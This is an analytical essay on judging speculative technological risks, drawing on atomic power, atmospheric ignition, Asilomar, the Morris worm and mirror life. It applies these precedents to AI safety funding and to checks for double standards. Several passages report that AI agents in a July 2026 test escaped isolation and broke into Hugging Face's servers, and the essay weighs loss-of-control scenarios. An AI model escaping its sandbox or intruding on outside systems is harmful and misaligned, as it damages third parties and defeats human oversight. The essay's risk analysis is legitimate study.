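In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". He was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" (Badash, 1986), so his claim was about what was technically possible in 1933, and it was correct. People often quote him as proof that experts are too quick to rule things out, but they tend to leave out that half of the sentence.

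Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Rutherford reasoned that speeding up the protons would take far more energy than the splitting released. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and that Niels Bohr also doubted it would soon have a practical use.

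Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, took the remark as a challenge. He realised that a neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, about 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei would be reacting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

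Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and had the British authorities keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Its main example relied on neutrons that stick together in pairs, and another reaction would have used up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the idea until physicists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in late 1938. One reader objected that Szilard's guess was less eccentric than it looks now, because Rutherford had proposed such neutron pairs in 1920. The patent still lacked fission, the essential ingredient.

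Szilard was ready when fission was discovered. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone had concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years. Whether being ready changed much is less clear. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, published a case study by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately checked them. According to the summary, Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military. He did persuade physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several governments to start nuclear programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany somewhat, but Germany was far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a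 committee, but it doesn't seem to have caused the American project to speed up later.

The Szilard case is good evidence that a technical limit can disappear in about five years and that one person's unpaid thinking can save time later, but it is poor evidence that early warnings change the outcome. It also doesn't support funding every speculative idea, since a funder would have been right to reject Szilard on the evidence available in 1934, though wrong to keep rejecting him in 1939.

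### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

While physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer of air, the reaction might spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to him that accepting Nazi rule would be better than running such a risk. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, said in 1982 that he had never believed Teller's idea. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

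Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later wrote up the argument against ignition. A nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so they compared the two rates. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react nearly every time they collide. They still found that radiation carried away more energy than the reactions produced at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but none of the bombs under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

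The paper is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, so Wellerstein isn't sure that the scientists relied on quite the same reasoning before the test. In a second Nuclear Secrecy Blog article, he points out that the paper also ends less confidently than people remember, calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In October 1945, Teller had told a colleague that the first test was the riskier one because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory settled the matter in 1979. They found that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

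Someone who relies on a calculation like this also has to allow for the chance that it contains a mistake. A reader of Wellerstein's article mentions work on this problem that he did with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand. Let p be the chance of disaster if the calculation is right, q the chance that it is wrong, and r the chance of disaster if it is wrong. The total chance is then

(1 − q)p + qr

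If p is one in a billion, and q and r are each one in a thousand, the total is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the calculated figure alone. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so checking the argument is more useful than refining the number.

The investigation took a few physicists some time and didn't restrict anything. For a funder, this is the most attractive kind of safety work, because a small effort let people set aside a frightening possibility. The same method can't be used for AI. The physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate a worst case, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI system's behaviour.

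### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, of Stanford University, planned to take DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters and insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the modified bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments.

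About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the suspected danger. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous experiments were to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, and it began to relax them within a few years.

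Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and people with diabetes have injected insulin made by modified bacteria since 1982. This could be because the precautions worked or because there was nothing to prevent. The feared harm still didn't appear as the precautions loosened and the number of experiments grew enormously, so most of the work was probably safe all along. This record is much weaker evidence about the experiments that the scientists had put off limits.

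Asilomar therefore supports the modest claims that scientists can agree on a pause before anyone is hurt, and that a restriction can do little harm if people loosen it when the evidence improves. Pausing and later loosening the rules were both easier in 1975 than they would be for AI. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same public funder, whereas AI companies compete for customers and investors. The organisers also set aside deliberate misuse, which accounts for much of the worry about AI.

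### The internet before and after the Morris worm

In internet security, by contrast, people had warnings but did little about the underlying weakness. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, or about $184 million in all. According to the article, most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to make secure. But the early internet's designers chose protocols suited to a small community whose members trusted one another.

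In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between machines, apparently to count how many were connected. He had made it copy itself too often, and he couldn't stop it after releasing it. Within a day it had reached between 5% and 10% of machines on the internet. A court gave him probation, a fine and community service, and the US defence department paid for a centre to coordinate responses to future attacks. The weaknesses in the network's design largely remained. By the time businesses and the public started using the internet, redesigning it would have meant changing equipment that belonged to thousands of organisations.

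Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a chance to build security into the internet had passed, at great cost. Their cost figures are inconsistent. They put the annual damage in the "millions of dollars" but estimate consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions. They also say little about the drawbacks of tighter security. An internet that admitted only verified users might have been safer but spread far more slowly.

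The six cases were chosen as moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. The internet, tobacco companies and fossil-fuel companies are the failures, and pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts are the successes. This is a fair way to study how regulation succeeds or fails, but it can't show how often early regulation is worthwhile, because none of the cases involves a warning that proved false.

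The Morris worm is the closest precedent, in its mechanism, for claim B, in which AI agents enter outside systems without authorisation. It spread through other people's computers in a way Morris hadn't intended, using weaknesses that experts already knew about. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues cited an advantage of AI over the worm: developers can test it in isolation. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face. The newer case is more worrying because the agents weren't limited to fixed instructions, as the worm was, and could generate new ones.

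### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but doing so had been a long-term goal for some biologists.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had aimed to create mirror life, argued that nobody should create it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) judged that the capability was probably at least ten years away and would need large investments and major technical advances, but it could still describe a route. Researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts and to make mirror versions of those parts. Once they can do both, they could assemble a mirror cell the same way.

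The danger is that immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed shape doesn't fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares an invader's proteins for recognition, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones either. Adamala and colleagues, most of whom had begun as sceptics, therefore could not rule out lethal infections across many species of plants and animals, including humans.

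They also considered containment. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or a laboratory error might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk. Because there was no good remedy after release, they recommended that funders and regulators stop the work well before the last step, for example by preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and favoured research on detection.

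Institutions reacted quickly compared with the other cases. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, 19 months after the scientists' warning, the US government classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support, in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy, which covers much more than mirror life, would take effect in mid-November, and that several experts feared it would harm public health by stopping carefully regulated research. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, notes that the policy is not a universal ban on privately funded work. For the same reason, Think Global Health's *Mirror Life Addressing Potential Biothreat* argues that scientists' self-restraint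 is not enough.

Mirror life was still "strictly hypothetical" in July, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Related technology was advancing. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by scientists at the National University of Singapore, describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell that researchers assembled from non-living chemicals in 2026. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was neither mirror life nor fully alive. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

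The Singapore scientists accept that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism. Claim C has the same difficulty, which makes mirror life the closest of the five cases to it. The Singapore scientists add that researchers haven't agreed how early in the work to set a limit, because the early steps also lead to useful medicines. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva foundation GESDA, reports that GESDA's Gérard Escher argued at a meeting that year for a few narrow prohibitions instead of sweeping frameworks, partly because public stories about mirror life were going further than the science.

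Mirror life is a limited precedent for AI because a mirror bacterium offers few benefits that scientists can't get by other means, and no large industry wants to sell it. Highly capable AI could bring enormous benefits, and a large industry already wants to sell it. The response to mirror life shows that governments can act on a speculative risk when doing so means giving up little, but not that they would, or should, when it means giving up a lot.

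### The cases side by side

| Case | Evidence at the time | Feasibility | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic power, 1933 | Theory with an essential part missing | No known route until late 1938 | 12 years to the first bomb, under 7 after fission | The technology arrived; early secrecy had doubtful effect |
| Igniting the air, 1940s | Calculation from well-understood physics | Bomb feasible, ignition not | About 3 years before the first test | No ignition; later work ruled it out |
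| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Plausible mechanism, no recorded harm | Technique already existed | Months, gained by a voluntary pause | No known epidemic; rules relaxed |
| Internet security, 1976 | Recorded crimes and known weaknesses | Network already running | 12 years to the worm | Harm occurred; weaknesses largely stayed |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Experiments on molecules, the rest extrapolated | Route described, major steps unsolved | At least ten years, by the 2024 estimate | Undecided; US funding ban in 2026 |

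Of the four older cases, Szilard and the computer-security experts were broadly right, while the worst fears about ignition and recombinant DNA were not borne out. These cases are well known because they are dramatic or instructive. They are not a random sample of warnings, so their even split does not show that half of all such warnings are correct.

Some of the five precedents are also harder to replace than others. Without the Szilard case, a funder would still know from other inventions that technical limits can disappear. Without the Morris worm, the attack on Hugging Face would be enough to support spending on claim B. Mirror life is harder to replace because it is the only case in which governments restricted something that had not been built, while the danger was still a forecast. Anyone who says that governments can do this for AI relies heavily on a case whose outcome nobody knows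 yet.

### Which warnings people remember

Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings. Ten of the disasters happen, people prevent 20 that would otherwise have happened, and the other 70 warnings are groundless. The danger was real in 30 of the 100 cases.

Now suppose that decades later people remember nine of the ten disasters but only five of the 90 warnings after which nothing happened. Of the 14 warnings they remember, nine, or 64%, came true. That figure is too high because people forget uneventful warnings. A historian who finds all 100 warnings corrects this error and gets 10%, but that figure is too low because a disaster that somebody prevented looks just like a false alarm.

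When people take precautions and no harm follows, later evidence can help show whether the precautions were needed. One method is to see what happened after people relaxed them, as they did with the Asilomar restrictions on recombinant DNA research. Another is to check the original fear against later science. Better physics, for example, showed that there had never been a danger of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. A third is to compare places that took precautions with places that didn't. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, even in countries that had spent relatively little, and critics took this as proof of waste. But many of those countries used foreign software that its makers had already repaired, which weakens the comparison.

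Even a complete historical record would be misleading about the risk of extinction, because nobody can learn how often humanity dies out by counting past cases. A reader of Wellerstein's article on ignition pointed out that if the inhabitants of some planets had blown them up, only those on the surviving planets could look back on a clean record. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same reader thought that researchers could partly correct for this by using the timing of events, such as when a planet formed.

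### The argument that AI has no precedent

People on both sides sometimes reject all these comparisons. Advocates of early investment say that older machines did nothing until someone used them, whereas an AI agent chooses its own next step, so the record of societies adapting to new machines is irrelevant. Sceptics say that nobody has lost control of a machine in the way claim C describes, so there is no record to base the fear on.

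If AI has no precedent, advocates of investing in AI safety can't use the atomic bomb to show that warnings come true, and there is no base rate for disaster. Nor can sceptics argue that this panic will fade because earlier ones did. The decision then has to rest on direct evidence about AI and on arguments about how it would cause harm. Such arguments can be strong. As Bommasani and colleagues note, nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

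"AI" is also too broad a subject for the claim. Swindlers impersonated relatives by letter and telephone long before they could clone a voice, so claim A has a history that banks can use to estimate losses. Precedents for claim B include the Morris worm and the decades of computer intrusions since. Claim C has partial precedents for some of its steps, such as coups, but none for the last step, in which people can't take back control.

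Hardly anyone who argues that AI is too unprecedented to compare with past technologies keeps to that argument for long. A minister might call AI unprecedented and then say that people were once afraid of trains. The minister is then using a precedent, and should explain why trains are a relevant comparison and mirror bacteria aren't.

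## Checking for a double standard

People use a double standard when, without a reason, they apply one probability or standard of proof to a technology's benefits and another to its harms. A minister who calls AI unprecedented and then compares it with trains is similarly inconsistent.

People can make two opposite mistakes here. Some treat an unbuilt system as certain to arrive because its effects would be so dramatic. Others plan on its arrival until somebody mentions safety, then call it hypothetical.

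### Sliding from "if" to "then"

Nordmann's 2007 paper on nanotechnology, which separated physical from technical possibility, is the best-known attack on treating unbuilt technology as certain. He noticed that ethicists often open with a condition, such as "if people could ever do this", and go on to a consequence that seems to need attention at once. He calls it foreshortening when they have forgotten the condition by the end of the sentence. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

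Nordmann has three objections to this kind of reasoning. He thinks people who reason this way are credulous, because they accept a prediction without asking what would have to happen first. They also use scarce ethical attention on futures that may never come. Finally, he argues that some of the questions they raise are unintelligible, because nobody can step outside human life to judge what a better kind of human would be. For example, he asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi, and finds no standpoint from which to answer.

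His example of credulity comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits (about five letters) a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. According to the draft, with similar progress patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020.

Two measurements four years apart can't support that date. The speed would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 20 letters, if it grew by the same amount each year, and 1.4 million bits a minute if it grew twentyfold every four years. Speech at 150 five-letter words a minute is about 6,000 bits on the same scale, so neither projection matches the forecast.

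Nordmann also doubted that there was a trend to extend, because nobody knew whether a device could find thoughts in the brain. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half normal speaking speed. The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. But the implants picked up signals meant for the speech muscles and did not read thoughts, so Nordmann was right to distinguish the two.

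Nordmann was less successful with AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI would take thousands of years was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that not being sure something is impossible is a poor reason to take it seriously. He compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. His logic was fair, and he was right to ask for evidence. But he was too confident in calling the prospect "incredible", because the expert panel surveyed in 2026 implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

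Calling AI safety unintelligible is a weak objection. The idea of a machine that keeps running after its owners have tried to stop it is easy to understand, while it is hard to say what a better human nature would be.

Nordmann treats the response to global warming as a model of good practice. He says politicians and the public first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. They paid attention to the present conditions that determine whether the "if" comes true.

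### What critics and defenders of speculation agree on

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that some very unlikely events would be so bad that it makes sense to prepare for them. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared it would destroy the Earth, and someone sued to stop it. Sven Ove Hansson quotes and answers this example in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*.

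Roache's principle is sound. People insure their houses against fires that most of them will never have. But there are far too many unlikely disasters to prepare for them all, and the principle offers no way to choose among them. In the collider's case, physicists could show that the fear was unfounded. Hansson points out that particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth without destroying it.

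Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, add that preparing for a remote possibility takes attention away from present problems. While ethicists debated whether implants might read minds, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and personalities. Nordmann and Rip also note that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, because a debate about a technology's dangers makes the technology sound powerful. An AI company that warns about its own future products may benefit in the same way whether or not the warning is true, so the warning is weak evidence about whether the products are coming.

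They propose checking promises as strictly as worries, and complain that hardly anyone has a reason to hold people to account for claims in favor of nanotechnology. These critics of speculation thus come close to demanding a single standard.

Armin Grunwald, who studies how to assess new technologies, thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He considers it exploratory philosophy and never applied ethics. A funder who accepts this could pay for a study of how people might lose control of AI without treating the study as grounds for a ban.

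Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann takes too narrow a view of how people think about the future. Some try to predict it, but others plan towards a goal, explore several possible futures, or examine what a popular vision assumes about the present. Nordmann's criticism works best against prediction, but people can usefully prepare for an event without predicting it, as they do in a fire drill.

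Nordmann does not object to philosophers learning from an imaginary case without believing it. To tell a reasonable extrapolation from a fantasy, he suggests checking whether the vision underpins research that someone is funding now. Molecular assemblers mostly failed that test in 2007, but highly capable AI passes it easily.

### Hypothetical only when safety comes up

The opposite mistake is to be hard-headed about an unbuilt system only when someone asks for money to make it safe. The argument that people are doing this with AI has three premises:

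1. AI developers and investors act as if highly capable AI is achievable soon.
2. People refuse to spend money on safety because the same AI is hypothetical.
3. The probability that a system arrives by a given date is the same whether one is thinking about its benefits or its harms.

Anyone who plans on the system's arrival but dismisses safety work because the system is hypothetical has to change one of the two positions. They could do that by cancelling the investment that depends on the system, so the argument doesn't prove that the system is coming or that safety work is worth funding.

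There is plenty of evidence of the behaviour in the first premise. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion that year. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, comes close to making the whole charge. In Fortune, he contrasts the companies' aggressive spending with the lack of any matching restraint from regulators. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) attacks the excuse in the second premise by answering people who say that AGI is impossible or far off with evidence of how fast AI has progressed.

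The web developer Maciej Cegłowski has rejected the case for AI safety work. He thought that many of the arguments for it relied on vague definitions, and that the people making them looked like cranks. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) sorts his criticisms into 11 about the arguments themselves and 11 about how they look from outside. MIRI answered that appearances are useful only up to a point, and that the list of worried researchers, which included Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, looked respectable anyway.

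### Whether the same people hold both attitudes

The double-standard argument works poorly against Cegłowski. He doubted the whole story about superintelligence, so he wasn't counting on its benefits while dismissing its dangers. The argument also works poorly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't want governments to rely on forecasts of extinction but expect AI's benefits to spread slowly too.

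Yann LeCun is a harder case because he wants to build human-level AI. Bengio says the two have debated many times and have very different views on some of these issues. LeCun's best-known doubt, whether large language models will lead to human-level intelligence, applies to the promised benefits of those models as much as to their dangers. He could be accused of a double standard if he expected his own preferred systems to succeed soon but called their risks too distant to study.

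The leading developers don't generally describe the danger as hypothetical. Brookings mentions the one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which hundreds of prominent people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Russell has a different explanation of why such people carry on. He told Courthouse News that he believes each of the main companies' chief executives wants to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because investors would fire them. If he is right, a company's low spending on safety may reflect competition rather than disbelief, and telling its chief executive to be consistent about probabilities won't change much.

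So a group can contain both attitudes without any member being inconsistent. That doesn't excuse an organisation that takes both positions in its own documents, such as a finance ministry that counts on AI for growth in its ten-year budget but turns down a request for AI inspectors because the systems they would inspect don't exist. Anyone who alleges a double standard should name the person or organisation and cite both statements, rather than point to "the industry" or "the sceptics".

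### What spending shows about belief

People often treat the sums invested in AI as proof that investors expect it to succeed, but an investor can sensibly back something that will probably fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 billion into a project that would return $200 billion if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The fund breaks even on average if the chance of success is

10 / 200 = 5%

The investment therefore suggests only that the fund puts the chance above 5%. Even that may be too much to infer, because the data centres also earn money from existing products.

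Some of the money may also be going in the wrong direction. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), says that companies are spending trillions on scaling up the technology behind today's chatbots because they expect more computing power to be enough for AGI. If AGI needs a different approach, he says, no amount of scaling will achieve it. In Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, Russell estimates the investment at 50 times that in the Manhattan Project and thinks it has outpaced what the technology can do. Someone who believes this can't also use the spending as evidence that the technology is close. Russell can still object to the companies' gamble, because a gamble that is unlikely to pay off can still be dangerous if it does.

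A published target such as OpenAI's is better evidence than spending because it specifies a system and a date, but companies often miss their targets.

This objection defeats the claim that investors must privately expect advanced AI, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. An investor who thinks a 5% chance justifies betting $10 billion can't easily say that 5% is too small to consider when the subject is safety. The investor may have other reasons not to fund safety work, but can no longer reject it because the technology is only hypothetical.

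### From arrival to harm

The third premise is about the arrival of a system, and a system can arrive without doing any harm. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio treats the risk as a product of several uncertain probabilities.

To see how far apart benefit and harm can be without any double standard, suppose that a highly capable system has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. Suppose also that if it arrives, there is a 10% chance that it escapes control, and that if it escapes, there is a 20% chance that people can never get control back. The chance of permanent loss of control is

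0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Benefits need further steps too. If the system has a 70% chance of being reliable enough to sell, and a 50% chance of wide adoption if it is, the chance of a large economic gain is

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14%

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 17, even though both use the same 40%. A sceptic with these numbers hasn't contradicted himself, but he does need to justify the 10% and the 20%.

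Multiplying the average probability of each step can understate the chance that all of them happen. Bengio avoids this by averaging the whole product over the range of expert opinion. Suppose three steps are needed, and half the experts give each step a 90% chance while the other half give each 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the worried half put the chance of all three at 72.9% and the unworried half put it at 0.1%, which averages to 36.5%, nearly three times as high. Long chains of steps are therefore less reassuring than they look when people who find one step likely tend to find the others likely too. The same correction applies to long chains that end in a benefit.

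The benefit and the harm must also come from the same system for one probability to apply to both. An AI that handles most accounting would be very valuable but might be unable to evade its owners. An investor can be confident that it will arrive by 2030 and still doubt that the system in claim C will, because that system would have to escape human control. OpenAI's automated researcher is closer to the system in claim C, but it isn't the same system either.

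This is the best objection, because it can justify thinking that a system is likely to be built but unlikely to cause harm. The sceptic still has to say which later step is unlikely and why. That the system is "hypothetical" is not a reason to doubt what would happen after someone built it.

### Private bets and public rules

It is reasonable to want more evidence for a ban than for an investment, because investors agree to risk their money, while a new law can impose losses on companies that may not have agreed to it and on would-be customers who didn't. This was part of the dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

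The objection applies to compulsory measures. It gives a foundation no reason to refuse a research grant, since such a grant forces nobody to do anything. A government grant is partly compulsory because taxpayers have to fund it.

It also assumes that the bet is private. Hugging Face had no stake in OpenAI's July 2026 test of its agents, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When other people bear part of the risk, the investor's consent doesn't cover them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* says that physicists may have the power to gamble with everyone's future, but that nobody has the liberty to do so. When the physicist Frank Close called fears about the collider ridiculous, the article asked whether he meant that disaster was impossible or only very unlikely, which wouldn't be enough to dismiss the risk.

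Taken literally, that rule would forbid nearly everything, because almost any action has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A workable rule needs a level of risk that is low enough to impose on others, and some evidence that the activity stays below it. Car makers and airlines already work under such rules. Asking the same of AI developers is not a double standard, although they will find it harder to produce the evidence.

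### Swapping harm and benefit

Anyone weighing a proposal about future AI can check it for a double standard in a few minutes:

1. Name the system and a date.
2. Write down one probability that the system arrives by that date.
3. Use that probability in the case for the benefits and in the case for safety, and list the later steps in each case separately.
4. Swap the words "harm" and "benefit" in the argument, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, write down the reason.

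Suppose the finance ministry's budget assumes a 50% chance of AI that can do most office work by 2036, but the ministry rejects a research programme on supervising such systems because they are "hypothetical". After the swap, it would fund the research because the systems are likely to arrive, and leave the extra tax revenue out of its budget because the systems are hypothetical. Officials who find that version silly should find the original silly too. Once they apply the 50% estimate to both decisions, they may still turn the programme down, perhaps because the researchers have no promising method, but the researchers could answer that objection.

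Campaigners can fail this check too. Suppose one of them dismisses a cure for most cancers as company hype because nobody has built the AI that would find it, then says that the same unbuilt AI will kill everyone unless the government bans it. If someone else treated the cure as certain and the danger as hype, she would call them reckless. She needs to use the same probability that the system will be built in both arguments.

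She could still favour the ban afterwards. Extinction would be permanent, while a cure delayed by ten years would still help those who live to receive it. That is a reason to give the harm more weight. Opponents can reply by counting the patients who would die during the delay. But the permanence of extinction doesn't justify treating the system as more likely to exist when she considers its dangers than when she considers its benefits.

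The check detects only inconsistency. Someone who puts the probability of arrival at 1% in both cases passes, and so does someone who puts it at 99% in both, though at least one of them is badly wrong.

### When the opposite is equally possible

When nobody can give a useful probability, people tend to argue from what "could" happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument. It can be negative (an action can lead to something bad, so people shouldn't take it) or positive (an action can lead to something good, so they should).

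Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to a weapons factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He should obviously stop, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to halt research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic years later. That argument is much weaker because halting the research could deny patients a cure, while the visitor loses nothing by putting down the pistol.

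Mere possibilities are a problem because they are endless. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. People notice the possibilities that someone has already suggested to them, especially those that suit their opinions. To counter this, Hansson proposes two tests for finding possibilities that support the other side.

One check is to ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. If so, the original argument fails. This doesn't prove that people should go ahead, because equally good opposing arguments cancel out. In *Better safe than sorry*, Scott Aaronson uses the idea satirically to demand that the Large Hadron Collider start work at once, since nobody can rule out that aliens will visit next year and find us laughable for not having produced a Higgs boson, the particle physicists built it to look for.

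The other test is to ask whether the effect would be just as plausible without the action. Hansson considers the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people would fund instead, so the worry is no reason to single out nanotechnology. He treats hopes the same way. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, so until someone outlines a method, this possibility is a reason to support research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

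When two opposite possibilities are equally speculative, evidence about other risks can settle the decision. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism came from a 1998 article that relied on falsified data. Hansson admits that science can't prove with certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism. But studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. It is equally possible, and equally unsupported, that the vaccine protects against autism. The fear therefore gives parents no reason to refuse the vaccine, and the danger of measles is a good reason to accept it.

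The tests also apply to hopes about AI. Courthouse News lists drug discovery among the technology's promised benefits, and someone might argue that AI could cure cancer, so governments should speed up development of the most capable models. But the same knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon. This opposite effect has at least some support, because developers have been unable to rule out such help from their own models. The cure might also come from a narrow program trained only on proteins, or from ordinary laboratory work. The argument therefore supports medical research and perhaps some kinds of AI. It would support faster development of the most capable general models only if someone showed why the cure depended on them.

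The same test can be applied to the fear in claim C. Nobody can lose control of a highly capable AI that doesn't exist, so the harm depends on building it, and the argument passes the test that the gap between rich and poor failed. The opposite effect is harder to judge. Cheaper software wouldn't matter as much as a permanent loss of control, so the benefit would have to be of a similar size, such as stopping a pandemic that would otherwise have ended civilisation. AI isn't known to have done anything like that, though a disaster that never happened would be hard to recognise. By contrast, the July attack gives the early steps of claim C better support than a mere possibility has.

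The last step has no such support, so anyone who wants to restrict AI because of claim C has to explain why a more capable system would be so much harder to stop than July's agents were.

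## Deciding how much to spend

A funder who has settled on one probability that a system will arrive can turn it into a spending limit. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that the system arrives during the period the work covers
- h, the chance that it does the harm if it arrives
- r, the share of that risk the work removes
- D, the loss in money if the harm happens

The work is worth paying for if its cost is less than

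p × h × r × D

If a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down next year, the probability that it exists (p) is 1, because it has already been built, and the probability that it burns down (h) is 0.1%. A sprinkler system that halved the risk would be worth up to 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $300,000, or $150 a year.

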